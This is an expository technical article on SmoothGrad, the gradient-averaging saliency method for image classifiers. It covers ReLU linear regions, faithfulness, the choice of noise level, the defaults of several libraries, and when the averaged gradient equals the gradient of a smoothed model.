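# SmoothGrad and what gradients averaged over noisy inputs say about a model

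## Input gradients, saliency maps and decision boundaries

SmoothGrad explains the output of a classifier, usually one that labels images. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and computes the gradient for each copy, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to small changes in each pixel. It then averages these gradients. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *SmoothGrad* because pictures made from a single gradient, as was done before, tend to look like scattered dots. The averaged pictures look cleaner. It is harder to tell whether they also describe the classifier correctly, which depends on how quickly the gradient can change from one input to the next and on what a reader wants to learn from the picture.

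### Class scores and probabilities

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers (for a colour image, three brightness values per pixel), and computes a class score, or logit, for each class it can predict. Scores can be any size, positive or negative, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. We write f(x) for the score of the class being explained, usually the predicted one.

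Most classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

P_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Two classes with scores 2.5 and 1.9 get probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between scores.

Scores and probabilities can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, differentiated the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the score. When they synthesised images typical of a class, they noted that a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, and they kept to scores for their explanations of single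 images too. There is also a numerical reason. With two classes A and B, the chain rule gives

∇P_A = P_A (1 − P_A) ∇(f_A − f_B)

and the factor in front is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided but about 0.001 when P_A is 0.999. The probability of a confident prediction can barely respond to the input while the scores underneath respond strongly. Smilkov and colleagues differentiate the score, so the score is what matters for SmoothGrad.

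### The input gradient

The input gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of derivatives of the score with respect to each input feature. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. Its derivatives are x₂ and x₁, so at the input (2, 3), where the score is 6, the gradient is (3, 2). For a small change h in the input, the gradient gives the estimate

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · h

If both features rise by 0.1, the gradient estimate of the score is 6.5, and the true value is 6.51. If both rise by 1, the estimate is 11 and the true value is 12. The error shrinks faster than the step does, and no other linear function has that property at (2, 3). In this sense the gradient is the best linear description of a score, but only for very small changes.

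Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of gradients with linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight is a reasonable measure of that pixel's importance. Near any one image, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score, even though the network is not linear overall, and the gradient gives the weights. Computing the gradient takes little computation, because backpropagation, which is also used in training, finds the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass.

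### Linear regions in ReLU networks

Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, outputs the result if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. A network with two of them shows what follows for the gradient:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Each unit is either active or silent, so the plane of inputs falls into four regions with a different linear formula in each.

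| Active units | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + 5x₂ − 3 | (1, 5) |
| only the first | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 3 | (3, 3) |
| only the second | −2x₁ + 2x₂ | (−2, 2) |
| neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

At (1, 0.9) the gradient is (1, 5), so the second feature appears five times as influential as the first. At (1, 1.1) the gradient is (3, 3), and the two features appear equally influential. The gradient jumps at (1, 1), where the second unit switches off, but the score is continuous because both formulas give 3 there.

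Real networks behave the same way but have far more regions. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) describe each region by its activation pattern, the list of active units, and prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polyhedron. Within each region the network reduces to one matrix, and each row of this matrix is the gradient of one output (*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2020). Two neighbouring regions can have the same slope, but *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) treats this as a degenerate case, which arises only for a vanishingly small set of weights when the two patterns differ by one unit.

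The distance from an input to the nearest border is the smallest value, across all units, of the size of a unit's weighted sum divided by the length of that sum's gradient. At (1, 0.9) the second unit gives 0.1/√2, or about 0.07, and the first gives about 0.64, so the nearest border is about 0.07 away. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured this distance at 10,000 random points for fully connected networks that they trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Throughout training, it stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, which would be 0.002 to 0.0075 for 200 neurons.

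These networks were small, and the figure concerns how near the borders are, not how much the gradient jumps at them. In the two-unit example, one switch changes the gradient a lot because the network has only two units. With thousands of units, each switch may change the gradient slightly, and the total change over a longer step depends on whether these small changes add up or cancel. Closely packed borders therefore make a rapidly changing gradient possible but don't prove that there is one.

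### From gradient to saliency map

A saliency map is an image that shows one importance value per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of every derivative and kept the largest of the three results for each pixel's colour channels. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for red, green and blue gets the value 0.7. Because the sign is lost, the map shows that the score is sensitive to this pixel, but not whether brightening it would raise or lower the score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) also describes a version that adds up the three absolute values, which would give this pixel 1.0.

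Such maps carry information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge with a network trained only on image labels, and used its saliency maps to place boxes around objects. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, which is respectable given that the winner, at 29.9%, had also trained on object locations. The result is weaker evidence about individual pixels, because a colour-segmentation program filled in the object's outline from the map's brightest points.

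The maps look speckled at the level of individual pixels. Smilkov and colleagues show one for a photograph of a gazelle and call its match with the regions a person would pick out "rough at best". A bright dot beside a dark one marks neighbouring pixels with large and small derivatives. Ordinary training rewards correct labels for whole images and does not require neighbouring pixels to have similar derivatives. A few pixels also have derivatives far above the average, which makes them stand out even more as isolated points.

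The speckle may also depend on exactly where in input space one takes the derivative. Smilkov and colleagues moved in a straight line from one image to a slightly noisier copy (Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01) and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The two end images look identical to a person, and the network classified every image between them correctly. The derivatives still varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. This is one pixel in one image, so it shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how common it is. The result is compatible both with the view that the speckle is meaningless variation and with the view that it accurately shows the network's dependence on scattered pixels.

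### Margins and decision boundaries

The network predicts the class with the highest score, so the score of a single class does not determine the prediction. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive where the network predicts that class, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where it is zero.

Suppose that the two-unit network above computes the score of class A, that class B has the score x₁ + x₂, and that both features are positive. At (1, 0.9) the scores are 2.5 and 1.9, so A leads by a margin of 0.6. Where both units are active, the margin is 4x₂ − 3. Where only the first unit is active, the margin is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3. In the remaining two regions, B always has the higher score. The decision boundary therefore follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 down to (0.75, 0.75), where it bends and continues horizontally along x₂ = 0.75.

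At (1, 0.9), the gradient of A's score is (1, 5), but the gradient of the margin is (0, 4). Raising the first feature increases A's and B's scores equally, so it does not affect the decision. A saliency map of A's score would still show that feature as slightly important.

At a boundary point the margin's gradient has a geometric meaning. Move along any path x(t) that stays on the boundary. The margin m is zero all the way, so its rate of change is zero:

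∇m(x(t)) · x′(t) = 0

The gradient is thus normal to the boundary, meaning perpendicular to every direction along it, and points towards the side where the model predicts the class. This argument requires the margin to be differentiable at that point, with a nonzero gradient, so it fails at corners such as (0.75, 0.75). With three or more classes, corners also appear where the strongest rival class changes.

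The input being explained is rarely on the boundary, though, and the margin's gradient there need not match the normal at nearby boundary points. At (1.5, 1.6), only the first unit is active and the margin's gradient is (2, 2), which weights both features equally. The nearest boundary point is (1.5, 0.75), straight below, where the normal is (0, 4). Following the gradient would mean changing both features to flip the prediction, but the shortest way is to change only the second. As the input moves down to the boundary, it crosses the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient changes but the predicted class does not. Lee and colleagues distinguish the function's linear regions from the classes' decision regions, two partitions of the input space that are easy to confuse.

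### Faithfulness and the size of a change

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour. This is separate from whether the explanation looks sensible to a person or is right about the world. Baehrens and colleagues stress that their gradients explain the model, which "may or may not capture the true situation". If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water.

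Whether an explanation is faithful depends on which of the model's behaviours it is meant to explain. Mucsányi and colleagues use a demanding standard they call soundness, which requires an explanation to give the true causes of the prediction, and they argue that nothing much simpler than the network itself could fully meet it. They accept that the gradient is exactly right about infinitesimal changes to one pixel at a time, but they doubt that anyone needs to know why a network made its prediction for this image rather than for an imperceptibly different one.

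People who look at a saliency map often want to know how the score behaves over a wider range, and a correct derivative can badly mislead them about that. Consider a one-feature score with a fine ripple, f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x). It stays within 0.1 of the straight line f = x, and it rises from 0 to about 0.97 between x = 0 and x = 1. Its derivative, 1 + 5·cos(50x), swings between −4 and 6. Near x = 0.063 the derivative is about −4, so a tiny increase in the feature lowers the score. Finding the smallest change that lowers the score requires that local value, but a number close to 1 is more useful for judging whether the score generally rises with the feature.

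A gradient can also be small for a feature that has a strong overall effect. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 5 as a feature x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 5 for larger values. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the score to 0. This is usually called saturation, and Smilkov and colleagues mention it as a known weakness of gradients.

Measuring a trend requires choosing how wide a neighbourhood to consider, and the choice can change the result. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count this choice among the assumptions that an explanation rests on and that its users should report. Baehrens and colleagues showed the effect of neighbourhood width in an early experiment. They approximated a classifier with a smoother model of adjustable width and took gradients from that model. At the width that best matched the classifier,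 the gradients vanished everywhere except near the class boundaries. A larger width gave gradients inside the class regions that pointed towards the other class, which they considered more useful in practice. At an even larger width, some gradients pointed the wrong way.

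## How SmoothGrad samples, averages and displays gradients

In SmoothGrad, the user sets the width of the neighbourhood with σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging the gradient exactly over this neighbourhood is infeasible because an image has too many dimensions, so Smilkov and colleagues estimate the average from a few dozen copies of the image with random noise added.

### The procedure

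The user supplies an input x, the class to explain, a noise level σ and a number of copies n. The computation then runs as follows:

1. Draw one random value for every input feature from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A colour image needs three values per pixel.
2. Add these values to x, run the noisy copy through the network and read off the score of the chosen class.
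3. Backpropagate from that score to get the gradient at the noisy copy.
4. Do this n times with fresh noise and average the n gradients, feature by feature.
5. Turn the average into a picture.

With εᵢ for the noise in copy i, the first four steps compute

SG(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + εᵢ)

SmoothGrad doesn't change the network's weights, so it needs no retraining. It computes the gradient for the same class on every noisy copy of the input, even when the noise makes the network predict a different class.

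The two-unit network from the previous section can serve as an example. Its score is 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂), and at (1, 0.9) its gradient is (1, 5). Suppose σ is 0.1 and the random draws produce these four copies:

| Noise | Noisy copy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, −0.02) | (1.05, 0.88) | (1, 5) |
| (−0.12, 0.06) | (0.88, 0.96) | (3, 3) |
| (0.08, 0.10) | (1.08, 1.00) | (1, 5) |
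| (−0.03, −0.11) | (0.97, 0.79) | (1, 5) |

The average is (1.5, 4.5). The second copy has crossed the line x₁ = x₂, where the second unit switches off, so its gradient pulls the average towards (3, 3). With unlimited copies, 76% would stay on the original side of the line and the average would settle at (1.48, 4.52). This average is a blend of the gradients in the two regions, weighted by how often the noise lands in each, and it isn't the network's gradient at any input.

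The average of four copies came this close by luck. If two of them had crossed the line, it would have been (2, 4). The typical sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so in the first component it is about 0.38 with 5 copies, 0.12 with 50 and 0.09 with 100. More copies bring the average closer to (1.48, 4.52), not to the original gradient of (1, 5).

Each noisy copy of the input needs its own forward and backward pass, so a map averaged over 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

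### Noise level and number of copies

Smilkov and colleagues give the noise level as a percentage of the range of input values. If pixels run from 0 to 255, 10% noise means σ is 25.5. They compared several levels on five ImageNet photographs of gazelles, with 50 copies per map, and thought 10–20% best balanced a sharp map with the structure of the original image, though they noted that the ideal level depends on the input. A similar comparison on five handwritten digits used 100 copies per map.

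If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recommended noise is easily visible and 10 to 20 times as large as the 0.01 in the one-pixel plot that motivated the method. The plot is a reason to distrust a gradient taken at a single point, but it doesn't show how wide the averaging should be.

With the noise fixed at 10%, Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. In an example in *AdaptGrad* (2024), which proposes a modified sampling scheme, the map also settles at around 50 to 70 copies. This is expected from the square-root rule, since doubling the copies from 50 to 100 removes only 29% of the remaining sampling error. A stable map suggests that the average has nearly converged, but it is not evidence that the average describes the original classifier well.

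Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some noisy values fall outside the range of real inputs. With pixels between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.2, a black pixel becomes negative in half of the copies and a dark pixel at 0.1 in 31%, while a mid-grey pixel leaves the range in only about 1%. *AdaptGrad* reports that up to 12.62% of samples are out of range and argues that they cause much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps.

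A noisy photograph still looks like a photograph of the same thing, but for some kinds of data, hardly any noisy copy is a possible input. In *BayesGrad*, Akita, Nakago and colleagues (2018) applied SmoothGrad to networks that predict the properties of molecules. An atom's features are discrete, so after Gaussian noise is added to them, they no longer correspond to a real atom. They note that word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models, have a similar problem.

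### The experiments of 2017

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. They had no independent record of which pixels the networks relied on, so they judged the maps by eye.

Their first criterion was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from a reference image, often a black one, to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

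SmoothGrad's advantage over Guided Backpropagation was less clear. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at the ReLU units during the backward pass, produced the sharpest maps. But it was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. Smilkov and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggest that noise may affect a network's sensitivity differently depending on the image's texture.

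The second criterion, which they call discriminativity, concerns images with two recognisable objects, such as a cat and a dog. A good map for "cat" should concentrate on the cat. They computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and coloured each pixel by the difference. SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects better than the other methods. Applying the same averaging to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation also made their maps more coherent.

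These results show that the pictures look better to the method's inventors, Smilkov and colleagues, who report no scores or independent ratings for the 200 images. Judging maps by visual coherence also assumes that the network relies on the object. A faithful map for the boat classifier that relies on water would fail this test because it would highlight the water instead of the boat. Averaging also suppresses whatever differs between the noisy copies, so we would expect a cleaner picture whether or not the suppressed detail matters to the network.

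Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the speckle comes from essentially meaningless local variation in the derivatives, and they call for further evidence for or against this explanation. Early in the paper, they concede that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle "reflects an underlying truth about how networks perform classification" or has more superficial causes.

### From averages to pictures

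The average is a list of positive and negative numbers, three per pixel for a colour image, and there are several ways to display it. Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice can greatly change the impression the resulting map makes.

A gradient map can keep the sign of each derivative or show only its absolute value. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative consistently means that brightening the pixel supports the class. In photographs, the sign depends on the context. Brightening a ball may raise the score for "ball" if the ball is white on a dark background but lower it if the ball is dark on a light background, though both balls matter equally. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures on ImageNet with absolute values.

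Google's PAIR group maintains the *Saliency Library*, which has two display functions. The greyscale function sums the absolute values of the three colour channels, and the diverging function sums the signed values. If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1, the absolute values add up to 1.2 and the signed values to 0, so the pixel is prominent in the greyscale picture but blank in the diverging one.

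A few pixels with extreme derivatives also make the map hard to display on a linear colour scale. If one pixel has a value of 100 and most of the relevant ones are near 1, the relevant ones get about 1% of full brightness and the map looks almost black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, so in a map of 299 by 299 pixels, the top 894 or so share the maximum brightness. This makes the rest of the map visible, but it hides how much more influential some of the capped pixels were than others.

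Some methods also multiply the gradient map by the input image. This makes sense for a linear model, where the score is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ and each term is the contribution of one feature. For images, it causes two problems. The product can show sharp edges from the photograph even if the gradient map has none, so it may look more precise than it is. A pixel with value 0 is also always 0 in the product, however sensitive the score is to it. If 0 encodes black, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background. If the same image uses values from −1 to 1, the mid-grey pixels disappear instead, although the picture is the same. Smilkov and colleagues show their comparisons with and without the multiplication.

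### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad as an average of signed gradients and discuss absolute values only as a way of displaying it. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a different quantity, because positive and negative gradients can no longer cancel.

Researchers use four kinds of average. Here, gᵢ is the derivative with respect to one feature at noisy copy i of the input, and ḡ is the mean of these derivatives.

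| Name | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σ gᵢ | the average slope, with its direction |
| Average of absolute gradients | (1/n) Σ abs(gᵢ) | the average steepness, in either direction |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | (1/n) Σ gᵢ² | the steepness, with extra weight on large values |
| VarGrad | (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² | how much the slope differs between copies |

The function f(x) = |x| shows how the signed, absolute and squared averages of the gradient differ at x = 0. About half of the noisy copies land to the right of 0, where the slope is 1, and the rest land to the left, where it is −1. With enough copies, the signed average is close to 0 and the variance is close to 1. The absolute and squared averages are both 1.

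All of these numbers are correct. Over the whole neighbourhood, the score doesn't tend to rise or fall with x, so the signed average is 0. But at every copy the score responds to x at full strength, and the absolute and squared averages reflect that. This feature would be black in a saliency map made from the signed average and bright in the other three maps.

Comparing the V with a straight line shows what each average leaves out:

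| Function and position | Signed | Absolute | Squared | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line with slope 1, anywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| V, at the lowest point | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V, a distance σ to the right | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

The absolute and squared averages are the same in all three rows, so only the signed average and the variance show whether a feature's effect is steady or reverses. For any function, the squared average equals the square of the signed average plus the variance, so a high SmoothGrad-Squared value can come from a strong trend, strong fluctuation, or both.

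VarGrad can be independent of the slope. For f(x) = x², the slope is 2x, which is 0 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 3, but the variance over noisy copies is 4σ² at both points because it depends only on how fast the slope changes. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) proves more generally that, for a sufficiently smooth score and many copies, VarGrad is approximately a sum of squared higher-order derivatives that does not include the gradient itself. The proof does not cover ReLU networks, whose scores have kinks like the one in |x|. In these networks, the variance comes from jumps in the gradient between linear regions.

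Papers use the name SmoothGrad for different averages. Sarpong and Commey write it as an average of absolute gradients, but note that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed model. Akita and colleagues average the length of the gradient vector for each atom, which also removes the sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines SmoothGrad as the average of any explanation method's output over noisy inputs, so whether the average keeps the sign depends on that method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) treats squaring and multiplication by the input as optional additions, which makes four versions of SmoothGrad, and considers VarGrad separately.

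### Library defaults

Software libraries differ as much as papers do. Captum is a library for explaining PyTorch models, Xplique does the same mainly for TensorFlow, according to its *API* documentation, and MONAI is a toolkit for medical imaging. With default settings, the gradient version of SmoothGrad computes a different quantity in each library. The last column shows the result of each calculation for a feature whose derivative is 1 or −1 with equal probability, as for |x| at 0.

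| Library | Default calculation | Copies | σ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | average of absolute gradients | 5 | 1.0, in input units | 1 |
| Xplique | average of signed gradients | 50 | 0.2, in input units | about 0 |
| MONAI | root of the summed squares, divided by n | 25 | 15% of the image's own range | 0.2 |

In Captum, the absolute values come from the basic gradient method, which returns them unless the user switches this off. A separate component adds the noise and averages the output of whichever explanation method the user chooses, and it preserves signs. Combining the two also affects VarGrad. For the function |x| at 0, the absolute derivative is 1 at every noisy copy, so the variance is 0, whereas the usual definition gives 1. SmoothGrad-Squared is unaffected because squaring removes the sign.

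Captum's default of 5 copies is a tenth of what Smilkov and colleagues recommend, which makes the sampling error about three times as large. Even with the signs restored, 5 copies can't average to the correct answer of 0 for |x|, because five values of 1 or −1 can't add up to zero. Whether the default noise is suitable depends on how the user has scaled the input. The default σ = 1.0 is 100% of the range for pixels between 0 and 1, which would obscure the image, but only 20% for pixels rescaled to run from −2.5 to 2.5.

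Xplique's SmoothGrad follows the signed 2017 formula. Its default of σ = 0.2 suits inputs between 0 and 1, and its developers recommend 0.4 for inputs between −1 and 1. For images, the current version by default averages the three colour channels into one value, so derivatives of opposite sign can cancel across channels as well as across noisy copies. An older version kept the channels separate. Xplique also differentiates the network's last layer by default. If that layer is a softmax, the map shows gradients of the probability rather than the class score, and the developers recommend selecting the layer before it.

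Xplique's *VarGrad* formula divides by n − 1, while Captum and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) divide by n. Dividing by n − 1 makes every value 25% larger with 5 noisy copies and 2% larger with 50. Because the increase is the same across the whole map, rescaling the map for display removes it.

MONAI's calculation is less standard. By default it squares the gradients, adds them up, takes the square root of the total and then divides by n. The map ranks features in the same order as SmoothGrad-Squared, but its raw values shrink as n grows, so the 0.2 in the table would be 0.1 with 100 copies for the same model. Raw values can be compared between maps only if both use the same n. The option that controls the squaring is called "magnitude". PAIR's library has an option of the same name, also on by default, and the same defaults of 25 copies and a noise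 setting of 0.15. A fourth library, PnPXAI, uses 20 copies and a noise level of 0.1.

MONAI sets σ from the brightest and darkest values in each image. A low-contrast scan with values between 0.3 and 0.7 gets σ = 0.06, while a scan that spans 0 to 1 gets 0.15, so the size of the sampled neighbourhood varies between images. If the user doesn't name a class, MONAI picks the highest-scoring class separately for each noisy copy. When the noise changes the prediction, the map mixes gradients of different class scores and doesn't explain the score of any single class.

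## The averaged gradient as the gradient of a smoothed model

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's average settles at a value that usually differs from the gradient at the input. That value is the exact gradient of another function, the smoothed model f_σ. Its score at x is the average of the original scores over Gaussian noise ε around x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

E stands for the exact average, without sampling error. At (1, 0.9), the two-unit network from the earlier sections has a score of 2.5, and its smoothed version with σ = 0.1 has a score of 2.46. The average score of the noisy copies in a SmoothGrad run estimates the smoothed score without extra evaluations of the network, which has to score every copy anyway. The four copies in the previous section score 2.45, 2.52, 3.08 and 1.92, which average to 2.49.

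### Exchanging the average and the derivative

Suppose feature i rises by a small amount h. The smoothed score then changes by the average of the changes at the noisy copies:

(f_σ(x + h·eᵢ) − f_σ(x)) / h = E[(f(x + ε + h·eᵢ) − f(x + ε)) / h]

where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the derivative of f_σ, and the ratio inside the average becomes the derivative of f at a noisy copy. If the limit of the average equals the average of the limits, then

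∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The right side is what SmoothGrad estimates.

This exchange works for every Lipschitz function, meaning one whose rate of change never exceeds some constant. The same constant bounds every ratio inside the average, so the exchange follows from the dominated convergence theorem, a standard result about limits of averages. The function can have kinks, because a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere and Gaussian noise lands on the exceptions with probability zero. *Asymptotics of resampling without replacement in robust and logistic regression* (2024) uses the same argument for functions of one variable. ReLU networks are Lipschitz because they have finitely many linear regions, and the slope of the steepest one bounds their rate of change.

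For f(x) = |x|, smoothing rounds off the point of the V. At x = σ, f has slope 1 at 84% of the noisy copies and slope −1 at the other 16%, so the slope of f_σ is 0.68, the signed average in the previous section's table.

### The gradients of the regions, weighted by the noise

In a ReLU network the gradient is constant within each linear region, so the average becomes a sum over regions:

∇f_σ(x) = Σ_r P_r(x) · g_r

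Here g_r is the gradient in region r, and P_r(x) is the share of the noisy copies of x that land in it. With σ = 0.1, only two regions matter at (1, 0.9). With σ = 0.5, the noise reaches all four:

| Active units | Gradient | Share of copies |
|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 5) | 50.0% |
| only the first | (3, 3) | 39.9% |
| only the second | (−2, 2) | 5.6% |
| neither | (0, 0) | 4.5% |

The weighted sum is (1.58, 3.81), compared with (1.48, 4.52) at σ = 0.1 and (1, 5) without noise.

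In a network with one hidden layer, smoothing replaces each unit's on-off switch with the probability that the unit is active. In the example, the first unit is active in 90% of the copies and the second in 56%. Deeper networks have no formula this simple, because the noise reaches later units through earlier ones. The sum over regions still applies to them.

The gradient at x gets no special weight in this sum. Suppose ten mutually perpendicular borders pass much closer to x than σ. A noisy copy lands on the same side as x of each border about half the time, so only about one copy in a thousand stays in the region that contains x, and the gradient at x has a weight of about 0.1%. With borders as closely packed as those Hanin and Rolnick measured, SmoothGrad's average may consist almost entirely of gradients from other regions.

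### A formula that needs no gradients

The smoothed score is also an integral, f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z) p(z − x) dz, where p is the probability density of the noise. In this form x appears only in the density, so only the density needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to x is p(z − x)(z − x)/σ², and therefore

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

Stein's form of the gradient multiplies each copy's noise by the copy's score, so the result points towards the noise that tends to raise the score. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) proves that it holds for every function whose square has a finite average under the noise, including functions with jumps. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents it as the formula to use when a model's gradients are unavailable or the model isn't continuous enough for the formula that averages gradients. *Smoothed Geometry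 for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses it to prove that SmoothGrad is the gradient of the smoothed model.

The drawback of Stein's form is a much larger sampling error. For the four copies from the previous section, it gives (0.22, 4.98), while averaging the gradients gives (1.5, 4.5) and the exact answer is (1.48, 4.52). Its error in the first component is usually much larger than this, typically about 12 with four copies, compared with 0.4 for SmoothGrad, because each term contains the whole score and not just its change. Subtracting f(x) from every score reduces the typical error to about 2.5 and leaves the exact average unchanged, since the noise averages to zero.

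For images this isn't enough. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values. If the model's score were exactly linear, SmoothGrad would give the exact gradient from a single noisy copy, while the estimate from Stein's form with 50 copies would typically be off by about 73 times the gradient's length, even after the subtraction.

### Conditions for the identity

The identity holds if f is locally Lipschitz, with some constant near every input rather than one for the whole input space, and if scores and gradients grow slowly enough that their averages are finite. The function exp(x²), for example, is locally Lipschitz, but its average is infinite once σ exceeds about 0.71.

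The identity fails for functions with jumps. A step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise has a derivative of 0 everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad returns 0 however many noisy copies it averages. But the smoothed function rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its slope at the step is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 2.0 at σ = 0.2. Stein's form gives this value.

Sarpong and Commey state the identity for functions that are "locally integrable with gradient of at most polynomial growth". This condition excludes the step function only if "gradient" has the broader meaning from distribution theory, in which the derivative of a step is an infinitely narrow spike rather than an ordinary function. A reader who takes the gradient to be what backpropagation returns would wrongly conclude that the identity holds for the step function, because the function is locally integrable and its gradient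 is 0 wherever it exists.

A safer condition for functions of one variable is absolute continuity, which *Fast approximations of the Jeffreys divergence between univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2021) defines and uses for a family of Stein identities. A function is absolutely continuous if its total change over any collection of intervals is small whenever their total length is small enough. Every Lipschitz function meets this condition, but the step function doesn't, because it changes by 1 over any interval around its jump, however short.

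The predicted label of a ReLU network and the output of a decision tree both have jumps, although the network's class scores do not. SmoothGrad gives a blank map when applied to the predicted label or the tree's output.

### Changes to the procedure that break the identity

Some changes to the procedure also mean that the result is no longer the gradient of f_σ, even for a well-behaved score. Each example in the table has one feature, with input x = 0 and σ = 0.2.

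| Change | Example | Altered average | Gradient of f_σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute values before averaging | f(x) = abs(x) | 1 | 0 |
| clipping the copies to the range 0 to 1 | f(x) = x + x² | 1.16 | 1 |
| rescaling each map to a maximum size of 1 | slope −1 to the left of 0, 10 to the right | 0 | 4.5 |
| choosing the top class again for each copy | two classes with scores x and −x | 0 | 1 for the first class |

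Sarpong and Commey write that the average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model. This is generally right for models with several features, but too strong for models with one. For |x|, the average absolute gradient is 1 everywhere, which is also the gradient of f(x) = x, smoothed or not. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with little noise, the average absolute gradient near (2, −3) is about (|x₂|, |x₁|). Its first component falls as x₂ rises, while its second rises with x₁. If both were partial derivatives of one function, these two rates would be equal, so no such function exists.

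Clipping moves some copies, which changes the gradients that enter the average. It also stops a clipped pixel from responding to small changes in x, but the gradient at the clipped copy doesn't reflect this. If the software treats clipping as the model's first layer and backpropagates through it, the result in the example is 0.66 instead of 1.16. The value 0.66 is the exact gradient of a smoothed model that includes the clipping.

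Choosing the class again for each noisy copy, as MONAI does when the user doesn't specify one, also gives an exact gradient, but of the smoothed highest score across all classes. In the example, this function is the smoothed |x|, which has zero slope at x = 0 even though the first class's score rises steadily.

Rescaling the finished average is harmless because it changes only the units. Setting σ from each image's brightness range is also harmless, as long as nobody compares the maps as if they came from the same smoothed model.

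### SmoothGrad as a linear fit

Stein's form connects SmoothGrad with LIME, a method that uses no gradients. LIME explains a prediction by altering the input many times, recording the model's outputs and fitting a simple model to them. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied C-LIME, a variant for continuous features that adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model to the scores by least squares. They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge to the same vector as the number of noisy copies grows.

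When the noise in different features is independent, the least-squares slope for feature i is the covariance between that feature and the score, divided by the feature's variance. The covariance is E[εᵢ · f(x + ε)] and the variance is σ², so the slope is Stein's form. A SmoothGrad map therefore also gives the slopes of the plane that best fits the scores around x. This again fails for functions with jumps, although Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function. At the step, C-LIME converges to 2.0 and SmoothGrad returns 0. Their version of Stein's lemma admits the step because it requires only that derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average.

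The equality also means that SmoothGrad maps can be added and subtracted. For example, the map of the margin between two classes is the map of one class's score minus the map of the other's.

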